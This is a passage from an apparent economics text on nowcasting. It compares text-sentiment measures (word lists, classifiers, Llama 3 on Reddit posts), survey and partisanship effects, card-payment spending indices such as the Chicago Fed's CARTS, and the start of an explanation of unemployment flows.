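A trained classifier, such as JoblessBERT, learns from labelled examples. Suppose researchers label 1,000 headlines as good news and 1,000 as bad. "Unemployment" appears in 20 good headlines and 60 bad ones, "record" in 60 and 30, and "low" in 20 and 30. For a headline saying that unemployment is at a record low, a naive Bayes classifier multiplies the ratios of good to bad, 1/3 × 2 × 2/3 = 4/9, which gives a 31% chance of good news. This is wrong because the classifier treats each word separately. If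 it also learned that "unemployment" and "low" occur together in 16 good headlines and 2 bad ones, it could replace their separate ratios with 8, and the chance would rise to 94%. Neural networks such as BERT learn these combinations without researchers having to specify them.

A large language model needs only an instruction, not labelled examples. Boss, Longo and Onorante (2025), in *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data*, used Meta's Llama 3 to judge whether each text signalled that unemployment in Europe would go up, go down or neither. In one example, a Reddit post about record-low unemployment, the word list of Fed vocabulary gave DOWN, while Llama gave NEUTRAL because the post describes the present and does not predict anything.

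| Method | Result for "Unemployment is at a record low" |
|---|---|
| List of words for rising and falling | Unemployment going down |
| Word scores combined with grammar | Good news (+0.3, illustrative) |
| Classifier using separate words | Probably bad news (31% good, illustrative) |
| Classifier that also uses word pairs | Probably good news (94% good, illustrative) |
| Language model asked about the future | No signal |

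The methods disagree partly because they measure different things, so a researcher has to decide whether the tone of a text or its prediction matters more. Some methods are also less accurate. Boss and colleagues labelled 194 posts about unemployment by hand and compared the methods using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama scored about 0.75. Two word lists scored 0.33 and 0.34, about what random guessing would achieve if the three answers were equally common. The lists had worked on central bank speeches and newspapers, so Reddit's slang and informal grammar probably explain much of the gap.

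### The tone of newspapers

The best-known news measure is the San Francisco Fed's *Daily News Sentiment Index*, which goes back to 1980. It covers articles of at least 200 words about the US economy, now from 24 newspapers. Its scoring method, from Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson's *Measuring News Sentiment* (2020), combines existing word lists with a new one built for economic news. Research assistants rated 800 articles from very negative to very positive, and the method matched their ratings better than any single word list did, though the rank correlation was only about 0.5. Errors on individual articles partly cancel out in the daily average, so the low correlation matters less for the index.

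Daily scores are noisy, so Buckman, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *News Sentiment in the Time of COVID-19*, smoothed them by letting each article lose 5% of its weight with every day that passes. With the same number of articles every day, the index on day $t$ is

$$N_t=0.05\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}0.95^{\,j}\,n_{t-j}$$

where $n_{t-j}$ is the average score of articles published $j$ days earlier. If the tone of the news changes abruptly and stays changed, the index covers half the distance in two weeks and about 79% in a month. The San Francisco Fed updates the index weekly, so despite its name it can be several days old.

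The news sentiment index fell sharply from January 2020, while the Michigan index stayed high through February and dropped in March. Buckman and colleagues describe this as a two-month lead, which is a slight overstatement, since they attribute the fall in the first half of January to tension between the United States and Iran, and articles about the coronavirus began around 20 January. Most American shops and restaurants were open until mid-March, so the early fall was a good warning about spring but would have been misleading in a nowcast of February's spending.

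Barbaglia and colleagues ran a more demanding test of news, using 6.6 million articles published in six US newspapers between 1980 and 2019. They built separate indicators for the economy, unemployment, inflation, manufacturing, the financial sector and monetary policy. Fifteen people scored the words in the study's dictionary between −1 and 1. A sentence about the manufacturing sector carrying "the brunt of the global economic slowdown" scores −0.125 for manufacturing, all from "brunt". Each indicator adds up the day's scores, so it falls when the news gets worse or when newspapers print more news that is just as bad.

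The benchmark contained past values of the target and three broad indices of economic and financial conditions, as they stood on each forecast date. From 2002 to 2019, adding news reduced the RMSE by at most 2.7% for the change in payroll employment, 1.2% for industrial production and 5.5% for GDP growth and inflation. The news helped mainly at longer horizons. Close to a release, official data already contained most of the useful information, so the news indicators are better suited to forecasting than to nowcasting.

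The results also depended on the topic. Payroll forecasts improved with news about "economy" but not with news about "unemployment". Five of the 24 combinations of six indicators and four targets were significant at the 10% level, when two or three would be expected by chance alone. Averaging the forecasts from all six indicators was more reliable and significantly beat the benchmark for every target except GDP. Even so, Barbaglia and colleagues found that the gains were concentrated around 2004, in the 2008 recession and in 2015–16.

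They also compared their indicators with the San Francisco Fed's index. The correlation was at most 0.26 in daily data but reached 0.66 in quarterly averages. The two teams' measures of the tone of American newspapers therefore agree on broad swings but only weakly on day-to-day changes.

### Reddit posts about the euro area

Boss and colleagues used posts from r/europe, the largest Reddit community for European news, to study what readers, rather than newspaper editors, thought worth discussing. From about 759,000 posts between 2012 and 2023, they selected those containing words such as "unemployment" or "inflation" and classified each one with Llama 3. The filter left 4,825 posts about inflation and 1,934 about unemployment, which is roughly 13 unemployment posts a month.

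Their main innovation was to let the comments change a post's label. Llama classified the comments too, and the researchers averaged the results:

$$L_i=\frac{S_i+\sum_{j=1}^{J}C_{i,j}}{J+1}$$

Here $S_i$ is the post's own label (1 for UP, 0 for NEUTRAL, −1 for DOWN), $C_{i,j}$ is the label of comment $j$, and $J$ is the number of comments. The post becomes UP if $L_i$ is above a threshold, such as 0.3, and DOWN if it is below −0.3. A neutral post with three UP comments and one neutral comment scores 3/5, or 0.6, and becomes UP. The post about record-low unemployment changed from NEUTRAL to UP in this way, at a threshold of 0.1, because the commenters thought unemployment could only rise from there. Comments changed the label of 15% of the unemployment posts.

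Boss and colleagues added up the labels for each day, smoothed the series and used it to nowcast monthly figures from January 2018 to December 2023. The table shows each model's RMSE divided by the RMSE of a benchmark that used only the previous month's figure. The newspaper sentiment comes from *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* (Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan, 2024), which covers 27 million European articles. Inflation swaps are financial contracts whose prices reflect the inflation investors expect.

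| Euro-area target | Reddit | Newspaper sentiment | Inflation swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Unemployment rate, over 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Unemployment rate, under 25 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Inflation | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Food price inflation | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Reddit sentiment was the most accurate predictor of every target. For the overall unemployment rate, its RMSE was about 9% lower than that of newspaper sentiment and 17% lower than the benchmark's, but the reduction against the benchmark was not statistically significant because it came from a few months. Both the Reddit and newspaper models outperformed the benchmark in one period after the Covid recession, when the benchmark missed large movements badly, and otherwise performed about as well as it did. For inflation, swaps were more accurate when prices began to surge in 2021,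 but Reddit was more accurate when inflation started to fall.

Selection probably inflates Reddit's lead, as with the search terms chosen for 26 countries. Boss and colleagues built 120 versions of each Reddit series, with different thresholds, smoothing windows and ways of counting comments, and the table shows the one that did best over the test period. There were only three versions of newspaper sentiment to choose from. Llama 3 may also have learned from its training data how European unemployment turned out. The Reddit series is daily, but the best version for unemployment averages the past 90 days, which contain about 40 posts on average, so a handful of users can move it.

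### Tweets and consumer confidence

*From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010) examined whether tweets could replace surveys of consumer confidence, using a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009. For each day, it divided the number of tweets containing "jobs" and at least one positive word by the number containing "jobs" and at least one negative word. Averaged over 15 days, this ratio had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's index. Averaged over 30 days and shifted 50 days ahead of the survey, it had a correlation of 0.64 with Michigan's.

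The word list produced obvious errors. It counted "will" as positive because of the noun, as in "a strong will", and so marked thousands of ordinary sentences about the future as optimistic. O'Connor and colleagues argued that these errors cancel out with enough tweets. That holds if the errors stay the same from month to month, but Twitter's volume grew fiftyfold during the two years, and the mix of users and topics probably changed with it.

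Pasek, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time*, found that tweets matched surveys best on questions about recent changes in the national economy, and less well on questions about people's own finances. The correlations were largest before 2012 and tended to be negative afterwards. Weighting survey respondents to resemble Twitter users did not restore the relationship.

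Conrad and colleagues tried to recover the original correlation but came to doubt that it had ever existed. They first reproduced the result almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.65 on a different collection of tweets. But when they changed the formula to divide the difference between positive and negative tweets by all tweets, including neutral ones, the correlation was 0.00.

Daily sentiment can be calculated as the ratio of positive to negative tweets, or as the difference between them divided by all tweets. Neither formula is obviously right, and they can rank two days in opposite orders. Suppose there are 100 tweets about jobs each day, with 20 positive and 10 negative on Monday, and 60 positive and 40 negative on Tuesday. The ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.5, while the difference divided by all tweets rises from 0.10 to 0.20.

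Sorting the tweets by subject made the result look worse. Job advertisements had the highest correlation with consumer sentiment, at 0.71, while news and politics had 0.17 and people's comments on their own jobs had −0.23. The correlation for all tweets also varied widely by year, from 0.21 in 2008 to 0.66 in 2009, −0.03 in 2010 and 0.54 in 2011. It kept growing as the researchers shifted the tweets further ahead of the survey, up to 100 days, which makes little sense if the main advantage of tweets is speed. Tweets and survey moved in the same direction from one day to the next 47% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance.

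Conrad and colleagues concluded that the 2010 match was probably chance. Confidence fell once and recovered once in those two years, so a match could easily be a coincidence, especially after heavy smoothing. Their evidence is about the mood of tweets containing one word, so it has little bearing on counts of people who report losing a job.

### Does sentiment help to predict spending?

Households that expect hard times might postpone buying a car, and their answers to a survey could then predict spending. They might also be gloomy because their income has fallen or prices have risen, which a forecaster can see without asking them. Economists separate these possibilities with a regression such as

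$$\Delta c_t=\alpha+\sum_{i=1}^{4}\beta_i\,S_{t-i}+\gamma' Z_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\Delta c_t$ is the growth of consumer spending in quarter $t$, $S$ is the sentiment index and $Z$ contains what a forecaster already has, such as past growth in spending and income. The test is how much more of the variation in spending the equation explains with $S$ than without it.

Consumer surveys predict spending, but most of what they predict is already in other data. Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox (1994), in *Does Consumer Sentiment Forecast Household Spending?*, found that past values of the Michigan index alone explained about 14% of the variation in spending growth, but added only about 3 percentage points after they controlled for past spending and income. Ludvigson (2004), in *Consumer Confidence and Consumer Spending*, added share prices and interest rates to the controls and reached a similar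 conclusion.

*News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting* (Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud, 2020) compared 22.5 million newswire articles with a standard collection of US economic series and found that news was particularly useful for forecasting consumption. Shapiro and colleagues found that consumption rises after an unexpected improvement in news sentiment. Both results are about consumption over the following months or quarters, so they don't show that news improves a nowcast made when card payment data are available.

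Survey measures of sentiment have tracked consumer spending poorly since 2022. Buckman and colleagues cite an estimate by Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel, based on differences between US states, that a fall of one standard deviation in the Michigan index would reduce consumer spending by 2.3%. The index fell from 101 in February 2020 to 50.0 in June 2022, more than four standard deviations. Extrapolating the estimate that far is unreliable, but it would imply a drop in spending of about 10%. Inflation-adjusted spending was instead higher in mid-2022 than before the pandemic, and it grew by roughly 2.5% to 3% a year from 2022 to 2024.

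High prices are one likely reason that sentiment and spending diverge, since they make people gloomy but also push up retail sales, which are not adjusted for inflation. Another is that spending data give more weight to people who spend more, while the survey does not. Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026) reports that sentiment fell steeply that month among people with lower incomes and small shareholdings, who account for a smaller share of spending than of the population. Employment also matters, because people with jobs can complain about prices and still pay them. In November 2026 the sentiment index was 51.5, barely above its 2022 low, while the unemployment rate was 4.0%.

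In Marketplace's *Does political affiliation affect how consumers feel* (2025), the economist Hector Sandoval said that sentiment was a good predictor of spending before the pandemic ("it worked perfectly") but has been noisier since, partly because of politics. The earlier studies suggest that it never worked perfectly, but Sandoval is right that party affiliation now affects how people answer sentiment surveys.

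### Party and the change of interview method

The Michigan survey asks people which party they identify with, at the end of the interview so that the question does not influence their earlier answers. Hsu (2026), in *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship*, compared the two lowest points of recent years, one under a Democratic president and one under a Republican. Hsu directs the survey. These are the results from web interviews:

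| Group | June 2022 (Democratic president) | May 2026 (Republican president) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 62.8 | 32.8 |
| Independents | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Republicans | 31.3 | 84.6 |
| Everyone | 46.3 | 44.8 |

The two parties changed places, and Republican households' finances are unlikely to have improved enough in four years to account for a rise of 53 points. A nowcasting model that used only one party's answers would mostly track elections. The national figure is safer because the partisan swings largely offset each other and it closely follows the figure for independents. Independents were as gloomy in 2026 as in 2022, so partisanship can't explain why sentiment is so low.

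Because the gap between the parties is so wide, the mix of respondents affects the index. If a sample had five too few Republicans and five too many Democrats in every hundred respondents, the index would be about 2.6 points too low. The share of respondents calling themselves Republican fell below its usual range in 2025, but Hsu points out that about one person in five reports a different affiliation when interviewed again, so the share can fall without any error in the sample. The county where respondents live is a steadier guide. Under the current method, the balance between respondents from Republican and Democratic counties is close to the balance in the population, which was not true of the earlier telephone interviews.

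Michigan replaced those telephone interviews with web questionnaires between April and June 2024, and people give gloomier answers on the web. Hsu could measure the difference because the survey had been running an experimental web version since 2017. In June 2022 the telephone index was 50.0 and the web index 46.3. The published index was 5.2 points lower in May 2026 than in June 2022, but the web index was only 1.5 points lower. The two versions have a correlation of 0.97, so a forecaster can correct for the change fairly easily. Without a correction, the switch would affect the forecasts of a model estimated on telephone data as if confidence had fallen.

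The latest figures show how hard the index can be to interpret. It rose from 51.5 in November 2026 to a preliminary 55.7 in December, above the 53.0 that economists had expected, according to Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026). The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and the December interviews were the first conducted entirely after the election. Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn, shows that the expectations of Democrats and independents moved in the opposite direction from those of Republicans. Respondents' views of their current personal finances, which bear more directly on what they can spend, got slightly worse.

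## Card and payment records as a measure of consumer spending

Card payments show how much people spent, unlike sentiment surveys, which ask people how they feel about the economy. When a customer pays by card, a payment processor passes the request from the shop's terminal through the card network to the customer's bank, which approves or refuses it. The processor keeps the date, the amount, and the shop's name, address and line of business, but not what the customer bought.

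The total card payments a processor handles are a poor measure of consumer spending, because the total changes whenever the processor gains or loses clients. Aladangady, Aron-Dine and colleagues (2022), in *From Transaction Data to Economic Statistics*, describe an index they built at the Federal Reserve Board from the records of First Data (now Fiserv), which handled about $2 trillion of card payments a year. First Data took over other payment platforms in 2014 and 2015, and its raw total fluctuated much more than official retail sales in those years. Most of the work in building a card index is removing changes like these.

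### From card payments to an index

The simplest correction is to divide by the number of merchants. Suppose 100 merchants use a processor and each takes $1,000 a week in card payments. A year later, total payments have risen 10%, to $110,000, and the number of merchants has risen 8%, to 108. Sales per merchant have risen about 1.9% (1.10/1.08 = 1.0185), so most of the 10% growth came from new clients.

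This correction works only if the new merchants sell about as much as the original ones. If the eight new merchants took in $500 each, they account for $4,000 of the total, so the original 100 sold $106,000, or 6% more than before. If the new merchants took in $1,500 each, the original 100 sold $98,000, or 2% less than before. Sales per merchant rise 1.9% in both cases.

Following the same merchants over time avoids this problem. Aladangady and colleagues built their index in six steps:

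1. They matched merchants to official industries. Each merchant has a category code, which it chooses itself, and a table from the Census Bureau and the BEA links these codes to industries. The codes contain mistakes. The one for vending machine operators, for example, included many travel companies.
2. They kept only merchants that were present throughout a 14-month window. The sample for January 2017 contains merchants with payments in every month from December 2015 to January 2017. A comparison with the same month a year earlier needs 13 months, and the extra one keeps out merchants that joined partway through the first month.
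3. They removed odd records, such as merchants with more than 40% of a month's sales on one day, which usually means that they send in several days' payments together.
4. They joined the windows. A new window starts every month, so they scaled each one to have the same average as the previous window over the 13 months the two share, and then averaged the 14 windows that cover each day.
5. They reweighted by industry and region. They set each industry's average level in 2012 to its level in the Economic Census, a count of businesses every five years, and used the growth in card sales to extend the series from there.
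6. They adjusted the monthly totals for the season with the same program that the Census Bureau uses for retail sales. They left the daily series unadjusted, but allowed for weekdays and the time of year when they analysed it.

In the window ending in January 2017, the second step, which requires merchants to be present throughout, cut the share of merchants in the sample from 80% to 29% and the share of dollar sales from 85% to 53%.

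Reweighting corrects for a processor's unusual mix of clients, as it did for Twitter's young users. Suppose restaurants account for half of a processor's sales but only a fifth of national sales, and shops account for the rest. If card sales rise 8% at restaurants and 2% in shops, the processor's total rises 5%. With the national weights, growth is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2%.

Following the same merchants introduces an error at the end of each window. Shops that are about to close tend to have falling sales, and the latest sample still includes shops that will close next month. Without a correction, the estimate for the most recent month, which a nowcast needs, would be far too low. Aladangady and colleagues used earlier windows to estimate the usual size of this error for each calendar month, then removed it. They made the same kind of correction at the start of each window, where new shops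 that are still building up their sales cause the opposite error.

The index still cannot capture openings and closures. If a crisis closed thousands of restaurants, they would drop out of the latest sample, and the index would understate the fall in spending.

### What the Federal Reserve Board's index added

The index covers shops, online sellers and restaurants, but not car dealers, petrol stations or building suppliers. Its filtered sample contained 5.5% of national sales in these industries in 2010 and 8.3% in 2018. Coverage varied by state, from 3.7% in Iowa and North Dakota to 15.1% in Nevada. The first estimate was ready three days after the month ended, compared with about two weeks for official retail sales.

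Early estimates of monthly growth changed as later windows came in. The standard deviation of these revisions was 0.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.4 points for revisions to the Census Bureau's preliminary figures. A 90% interval therefore extends about 0.8 points either way, which is wide for a series that typically grows by less than half a percent a month.

Aladangady and colleagues tested whether their card index added information to the preliminary official figure. The preliminary official growth rate over three months explained 48% of the variation in the final growth rate, and adding the preliminary card index raised this to 55%. The comparison is fair because they benchmarked their index to the 2012 Economic Census rather than to monthly retail sales, so the two series are independent estimates of the same spending.

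The index was most valuable to policymakers during the government shutdown of 2018–19, which delayed the retail sales figure for December 2018 by a month. Share prices had fallen sharply and policymakers were worried about the economy. The card index showed only a modest decline in December, but the official figure, published on 14 February, showed an exceptionally large one. By then the card index for January pointed to a solid rebound, which the official January figure later confirmed.

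The two sources' figures for December 2018 never converged. Even after years of revisions, sales excluding vehicles fall by 2.7% that month in the St. Louis Fed's *Chicago Fed Advance Retail Trade Summary*, a weekly series whose monthly averages equal the official figures. Cheaper petrol may explain part of the gap, since the Federal Reserve Board's index leaves out petrol stations. The rest could be an error in either source.

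Aladangady and colleagues used daily data for individual states to estimate how far spending departed from normal around Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, an analysis that monthly national figures do not allow. They adjusted for the weekday, the month and a trend. National spending in the index's industries was about 3% below normal in the days after Harvey and more than 7% below normal the day after Irma. It recovered within a week, but people made up little of the lost spending.

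To estimate the effect on GDP, they then added up the daily percentage shortfalls, divided by the 92 days of the quarter and multiplied by the industries' share of GDP, about 0.25. They estimated that the two storms reduced the annualised growth rate by almost half a percentage point, which implies a nationwide loss of a little under half of one normal day's spending in these industries.

Hurricane Irma's effect on sales in Florida differed widely by type of business. Over the month, sales fell by 21% at clothing shops and 9.5% at restaurants but rose by 12% at building suppliers. Grocery sales fell by only 3.5% because people had stocked up before the storm. These estimates may overstate the losses, because a gradual recovery in spending would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation.

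### The Chicago Fed's weekly estimate

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago combines several private series instead of relying on one. Its Chicago Fed Advance Retail Trade Summary (CARTS) estimates weekly sales at shops and restaurants, excluding motor vehicles and parts. The Chicago Fed's *Introducing CARTS* (2021) explains that the weekly index comes from a mixed-frequency dynamic factor model, which assumes that a hidden common movement drives all the indicators. In simplified form:

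$$x_{i,w}=\lambda_i f_w+e_{i,w} \qquad \frac{1}{4}\sum_{w\in m}R_w=C_m$$

Here $x_{i,w}$ is the growth of indicator $i$ in week $w$, $f_w$ is the common movement, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the indicator follows it, and $e_{i,w}$ is noise that affects only that indicator. $R_w$ is the weekly estimate of retail sales, which moves with $f_w$. The second equation benchmarks this estimate by requiring its average over the weeks of month $m$ to equal the official figure, $C_m$. To make this possible, the Chicago Fed divides every month into four "weeks", with the last running from the 22nd to the end of the month.

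Until the Census Bureau publishes $C_m$, the second equation doesn't apply, and the nowcast is the average of the weekly estimates. The first published nowcast, for June 2021, was a 0.8% rise. Past official figures contributed about 0.3 percentage points, because sales had fallen in May and the model predicted a rebound. Foot traffic and petrol sales contributed about 0.4 points, card payments contributed about 0.1, and consumer sentiment contributed nothing.

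Past values of CARTS are benchmarked to the official retail sales series, so they can't be used as evidence of its accuracy. The FRED Blog's *Early signals about retail sales* plots both series on one graph, and they look like a single line because of the benchmarking. A fair test has to use the nowcast as it stood before the official release.

The model has eight weekly indicators. The Chicago Fed reports how closely the monthly growth of each one matches the growth of official sales since 2018, with and without the year 2020:

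| Supplier | What it measures | Correlation, all years | Correlation without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Second Measure | Consumer transactions | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Advan Research | Visits to shops | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Numerator | Shoppers' receipts | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| SafeGraph | Card payments | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Facteus | Card payments | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Consumer Edge | Card payments | 0.89 | 0.54 |
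| Energy Information Administration | Petrol sales | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Morning Consult | Consumer sentiment | 0.58 | 0.11 |

The correlations are high mostly because the indicators and official spending fell sharply and recovered together in 2020. Outside that year, the best single indicator explains about 56% of the variation in official growth (0.75 squared), and sentiment explains about 1%. Petrol sales also have a much weaker correlation outside 2020. Only Facteus has a higher correlation without 2020, presumably because spending on the cards it tracks did not follow the national pattern in the pandemic.

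Weekly data are hard to seasonally adjust because holidays fall in different weeks from year to year. The Chicago Fed's *What's New in CARTS 2.1* (2024) describes a procedure that starts from the Census Bureau's monthly seasonal factors and adds weekly effects for shopping holidays. The 2024 version also accounts for extreme weather and the dates of tax refunds, whose effects could otherwise look like seasonal swings.

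### How accurate CARTS has been

*Tracking U.S. Consumers in Real Time with a New Weekly Index* (Aaronson, Brave and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a pseudo-real-time test, the index would have predicted official retail sales during the pandemic with a mean absolute error 50 to 75% lower than the consensus forecast, autoregressive models or other fast data. Other versions of the working paper give 70 to 85%, or "50 percent or more". The estimates evidently depend on the choice of months and benchmarks, and all of them come from a period when sales swung sharply.

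CARTS has done less impressively in calmer months. The table compares five of its published projections with official growth as it stood in April 2026, which is the average of the weekly values in the St. Louis Fed's database:

| Month | CARTS projection | Official growth after revisions |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| November 2024 | +0.4% | −0.1% |
| September 2025 | +0.5% | +0.1% |
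| October 2025 | +0.4% | +0.2% |
| November 2025 | +0.4% | +0.4% |

The June 2021 projection was more accurate than the consensus, which expected a rise of only 0.3%. The first official figure was 1.3%. Reuters' *US retail sales excluding autos likely rose further in September* (2025) reported the September 2025 projection while a government shutdown was delaying the official figure. The first release showed a rise of 0.3%, so CARTS missed by 0.2 points against that release and by 0.4 points against the revised figure in the table.

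The last four projections were all 0.4% or 0.5%. According to the Chicago Fed's *Tracking Holiday Spending with CARTS 2.2 and a New Dashboard* (2024), 0.4% is close to the median monthly change since 2018. Always predicting 0.4% would have produced slightly smaller errors than the model's over those four months. Four months are far too few to judge the model, but they provide no evidence that it beats this simple rule when sales grow at their usual pace.

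The official figure is also uncertain and keeps changing. In its October 2026 *Monthly Retail Trade* release, the Census Bureau estimated that total retail sales rose 0.8% in September, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points, and revised the August rise from 1.1% to 1.3%. By November, the St. Louis Fed's archive of vintages showed 1.5% for August. A nowcast that matched the first August figure would have been 0.4 points too low two months later.

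Timing also limits the value of CARTS, whose weekly detail is a bigger advantage than its speed. The Chicago Fed publishes its final estimate for each month one day before the Census Bureau releases the official figure. Its preliminary estimate comes near the end of the month, about two weeks before the official figure, but covers only the first half of the month.

### When the suppliers withdraw

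CARTS has stopped twice because suppliers withdrew their data. The Chicago Fed's *What Was in Your Holiday CARTS* (2024) explains that the bank suspended the first version in early 2022, after losing data from several providers, and relaunched it almost two years later with a wider set of indicators. The new version ran for about four months, until the BEA stopped publishing card data it used in May 2024. The Chicago Fed added data from Bloomberg Second Measure and resumed publication in July.

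That same month, the BEA also discontinued the price index that the Chicago Fed used to adjust CARTS for inflation. The Chicago Fed kept the old index as the benchmark for months before June 2024. From June 2024 on, it has used part of the consumer price index, which had moved very closely with the old index.

The Chicago Fed was still publishing CARTS in May 2026, when the St. Louis Fed's database added the weeks of April. Public agencies, like private firms, can discontinue a series, and a nowcasting model with eight data suppliers needs someone to maintain it. But such a model is more likely to keep running after losing a supplier than an index that relies on a single payment processor.

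### Spring 2020, week by week

The weekly CARTS series gives a much more detailed account of the start of the pandemic than monthly retail sales. The table shows the St. Louis Fed's values at a monthly rate, compared with the average for February 2020, $414 billion:

| Days in 2020 | Sales excluding vehicles | Compared with February |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 March | $435bn | +5% |
| 8–14 March | $450bn | +9% |
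| 15–21 March | $380bn | −8% |
| 22–31 March | $310bn | −25% |
| 1–7 April | $301bn | −27% |
| 15–21 April | $355bn | −14% |
| 15–21 June | $421bn | +2% |

The official figure for March 2020 averages the month's stockpiling and the collapse that followed, and shows a fall of about 5%. The weekly CARTS estimates show that households first bought far more than usual, then cut their spending by a third within about three weeks. The monthly average therefore greatly understates how far spending had fallen by the end of March. However, the Chicago Fed launched CARTS in July 2021 and later rebuilt it with other data, so these weekly estimates were not available in March 2020.

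From May 2020, policymakers had a public source of card data, the Opportunity Insights Economic Tracker. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues describe it in *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19* (2024). Its spending data come from Affinity Solutions, which collects credit and debit card records. The researchers compared spending with its level in January 2020 and used 2019 data to adjust for the season. One earlier year is not much data for estimating a seasonal pattern, but spending changed so much that spring that this hardly mattered.

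The tracker classifies payments by where the cardholder lives, whereas First Data's records show only where the shop is. Chetty and colleagues could therefore compare rich and poor neighbourhoods, using the average income in a cardholder's postcode as an estimate of the cardholder's own. They found that high-income people cut their spending most sharply in March 2020, especially on services that involve personal contact. Small businesses in affluent areas lost much of their revenue and laid off many low-paid workers. No official source could have linked these events within weeks, because retail sales data come from shops and contain no information about customers.

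The tracker also showed that the government's early stimulus payments raised spending sharply and the later ones much less, particularly among high-income households. Estimates from the first payments predicted the effect of later ones better than estimates from previous recessions did. However, the income of a postcode is a crude measure of a household's income, and people without a bank card don't appear in the data.

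### Do searches help to predict consumption?

Google searches are a less direct measure of spending than card payments, but the search data have always been free. In *Forecasting Private Consumption* (2011), Vosen and Schmidt combined Google search categories related to consumption into a few common factors and used these to forecast US consumer spending. Their forecasts did better than those based on the University of Michigan and Conference Board sentiment indexes in almost every test, both on the data used for fitting and on later data.

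Those two surveys are easy to beat, though, because the Michigan index adds little information beyond past spending and income. The test also covered only one recession.

Searches probably predict spending best for large purchases that people research beforehand. Choi and Varian found that adding data on searches related to trucks and car insurance reduced the error in predicting sales of motor vehicles and parts by about a tenth, and by about a fifth during the 2007–09 recession. People rarely search online before routine purchases such as milk or fuel, and these purchases make up a large part of retail sales.

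Neither study compared searches with card data, but the BEA's test of algorithms did, and Google Trends was the weakest of its five data sources. The Chicago Fed uses no search data in CARTS, even though Aaronson and Brave, who used hurricanes to link searches to unemployment claims, helped design it. Searches probably add little to a nowcast of total spending when card data are available, although they could still help with nowcasting spending on cars or in countries without card data.

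### What cards miss and what they misread

People have been switching from cash to cards, which makes card sales grow faster than spending. If shoppers in a town spend the same amount in two successive years but the share they pay by card rises from 60% to 63%, card sales rise by 5%. Following the same merchants doesn't correct this, because their card sales have risen too. A benchmark from 2012 doesn't correct it either, because it fixes the level of the series in one year and the growth still comes from the card data.

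The shift from cash to cards can raise card payments by a large amount compared with normal growth. In 2017 Americans made 30.3% of their payments by card and 8.5% in cash, measured by value, according to a survey that Aladangady and colleagues cite. If all that cash moved to cards evenly over ten years, card payments would grow by about 2.5% a year with no increase in spending. The shift distorts CARTS less, because each new official figure corrects the level of the series. The Chicago Fed added Numerator's receipts partly to cover purchases made without a card.

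Much consumer spending is missing from card records. The retail industries in the Federal Reserve Board's index provide the basis for only about a third of PCE. Most tenants pay rent by cheque or bank transfer, and insurers and the government pay for most health care. Card data can help estimate spending on some services, as they did in the BEA's contest, but a nowcast of total PCE needs other sources for the rest.

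Card data also measure spending in dollars, so they rise when prices do. investingLive's *US May advance retail sales +0.9% vs +0.5% expected* (2026) reports that Bank of America had used its cardholders' payments to predict correctly that sales in May 2026 would beat expectations. But sales at petrol stations were 26.5% higher than a year earlier because the Iran war had pushed up prices. Excluding petrol stations and car dealers, retail sales rose by 0.5%, the same as in April. The card data predicted the official dollar figure well but did not measure how much more people had bought.

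A price index can separate changes in prices from changes in the quantity bought, provided it is as timely as the payment data. The Chicago Fed estimates weekly prices with a model that uses online prices, petrol prices and official price indices. In a test on data since 2014, an early version had errors about 20% smaller than those of an autoregressive benchmark. Sales can rise in dollars without rising after inflation. The Chicago Fed's *CARTS* (2025) release of 5 December projected that sales in November 2025 would rise by 0.4% in dollars and not at all after inflation. Econbrowser's *US Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) notes that retail sales in October 2026 rose by 0.2%, slightly more than the consensus forecast, but fell after inflation.

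Even a correct dollar total does not show how many people are spending less. Visa's Spending Momentum Index compares the number of accounts that increased their spending over the past year with the number that reduced it. In late 2024 more accounts had reduced their spending than increased it, while CARTS showed retail sales up 3.1% from a year earlier. Both can be right if the increases were larger than the cuts.

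## The Chicago Fed's unemployment forecast, step by step

On 23 September 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago launched its Labor Market Indicators, a labour-market counterpart to CARTS that includes a forecast of the next official unemployment rate. The forecast combines benefit claims, Google searches, job adverts, surveys and the consensus forecast. The bank has published its method and tested the model with some of the data removed, so the contribution of each kind of data is easier to see than in most nowcasts.

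The bank issues each month's forecast twice, in an advance version 7 to 10 days before the official rate and a final version a day or two before it. For November 2026, the Chicago Fed (2026) scheduled the advance version for 24 November and the final version for 3 December, ahead of the official rate on 4 December. The reference week ended on 14 November, so even the advance version came out ten days after the week it described.

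### How flows set the unemployment rate

Economists sometimes compare unemployment to the water in a bathtub, which changes level only when the inflow and outflow differ. The inflow is people who lose or leave jobs, and the outflow is people who find them. Suppose a labour force of 10,000 includes 441 unemployed people. Each month, 1.2% of the 9,559 people with jobs become unemployed, and 26% of the unemployed find work. Both flows are 115 people, so the unemployment rate stays at 4.4%.

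Now suppose firms hire less, and the share of unemployed people who find work each month falls to 24%. In the first month 106 people leave unemployment while 115 still enter it, so the rate rises to 4.5%. It keeps rising by smaller and smaller steps, because a larger pool of unemployed people also means more people finding work. Each month it covers about a quarter of the remaining distance to the level where the flows balance again:

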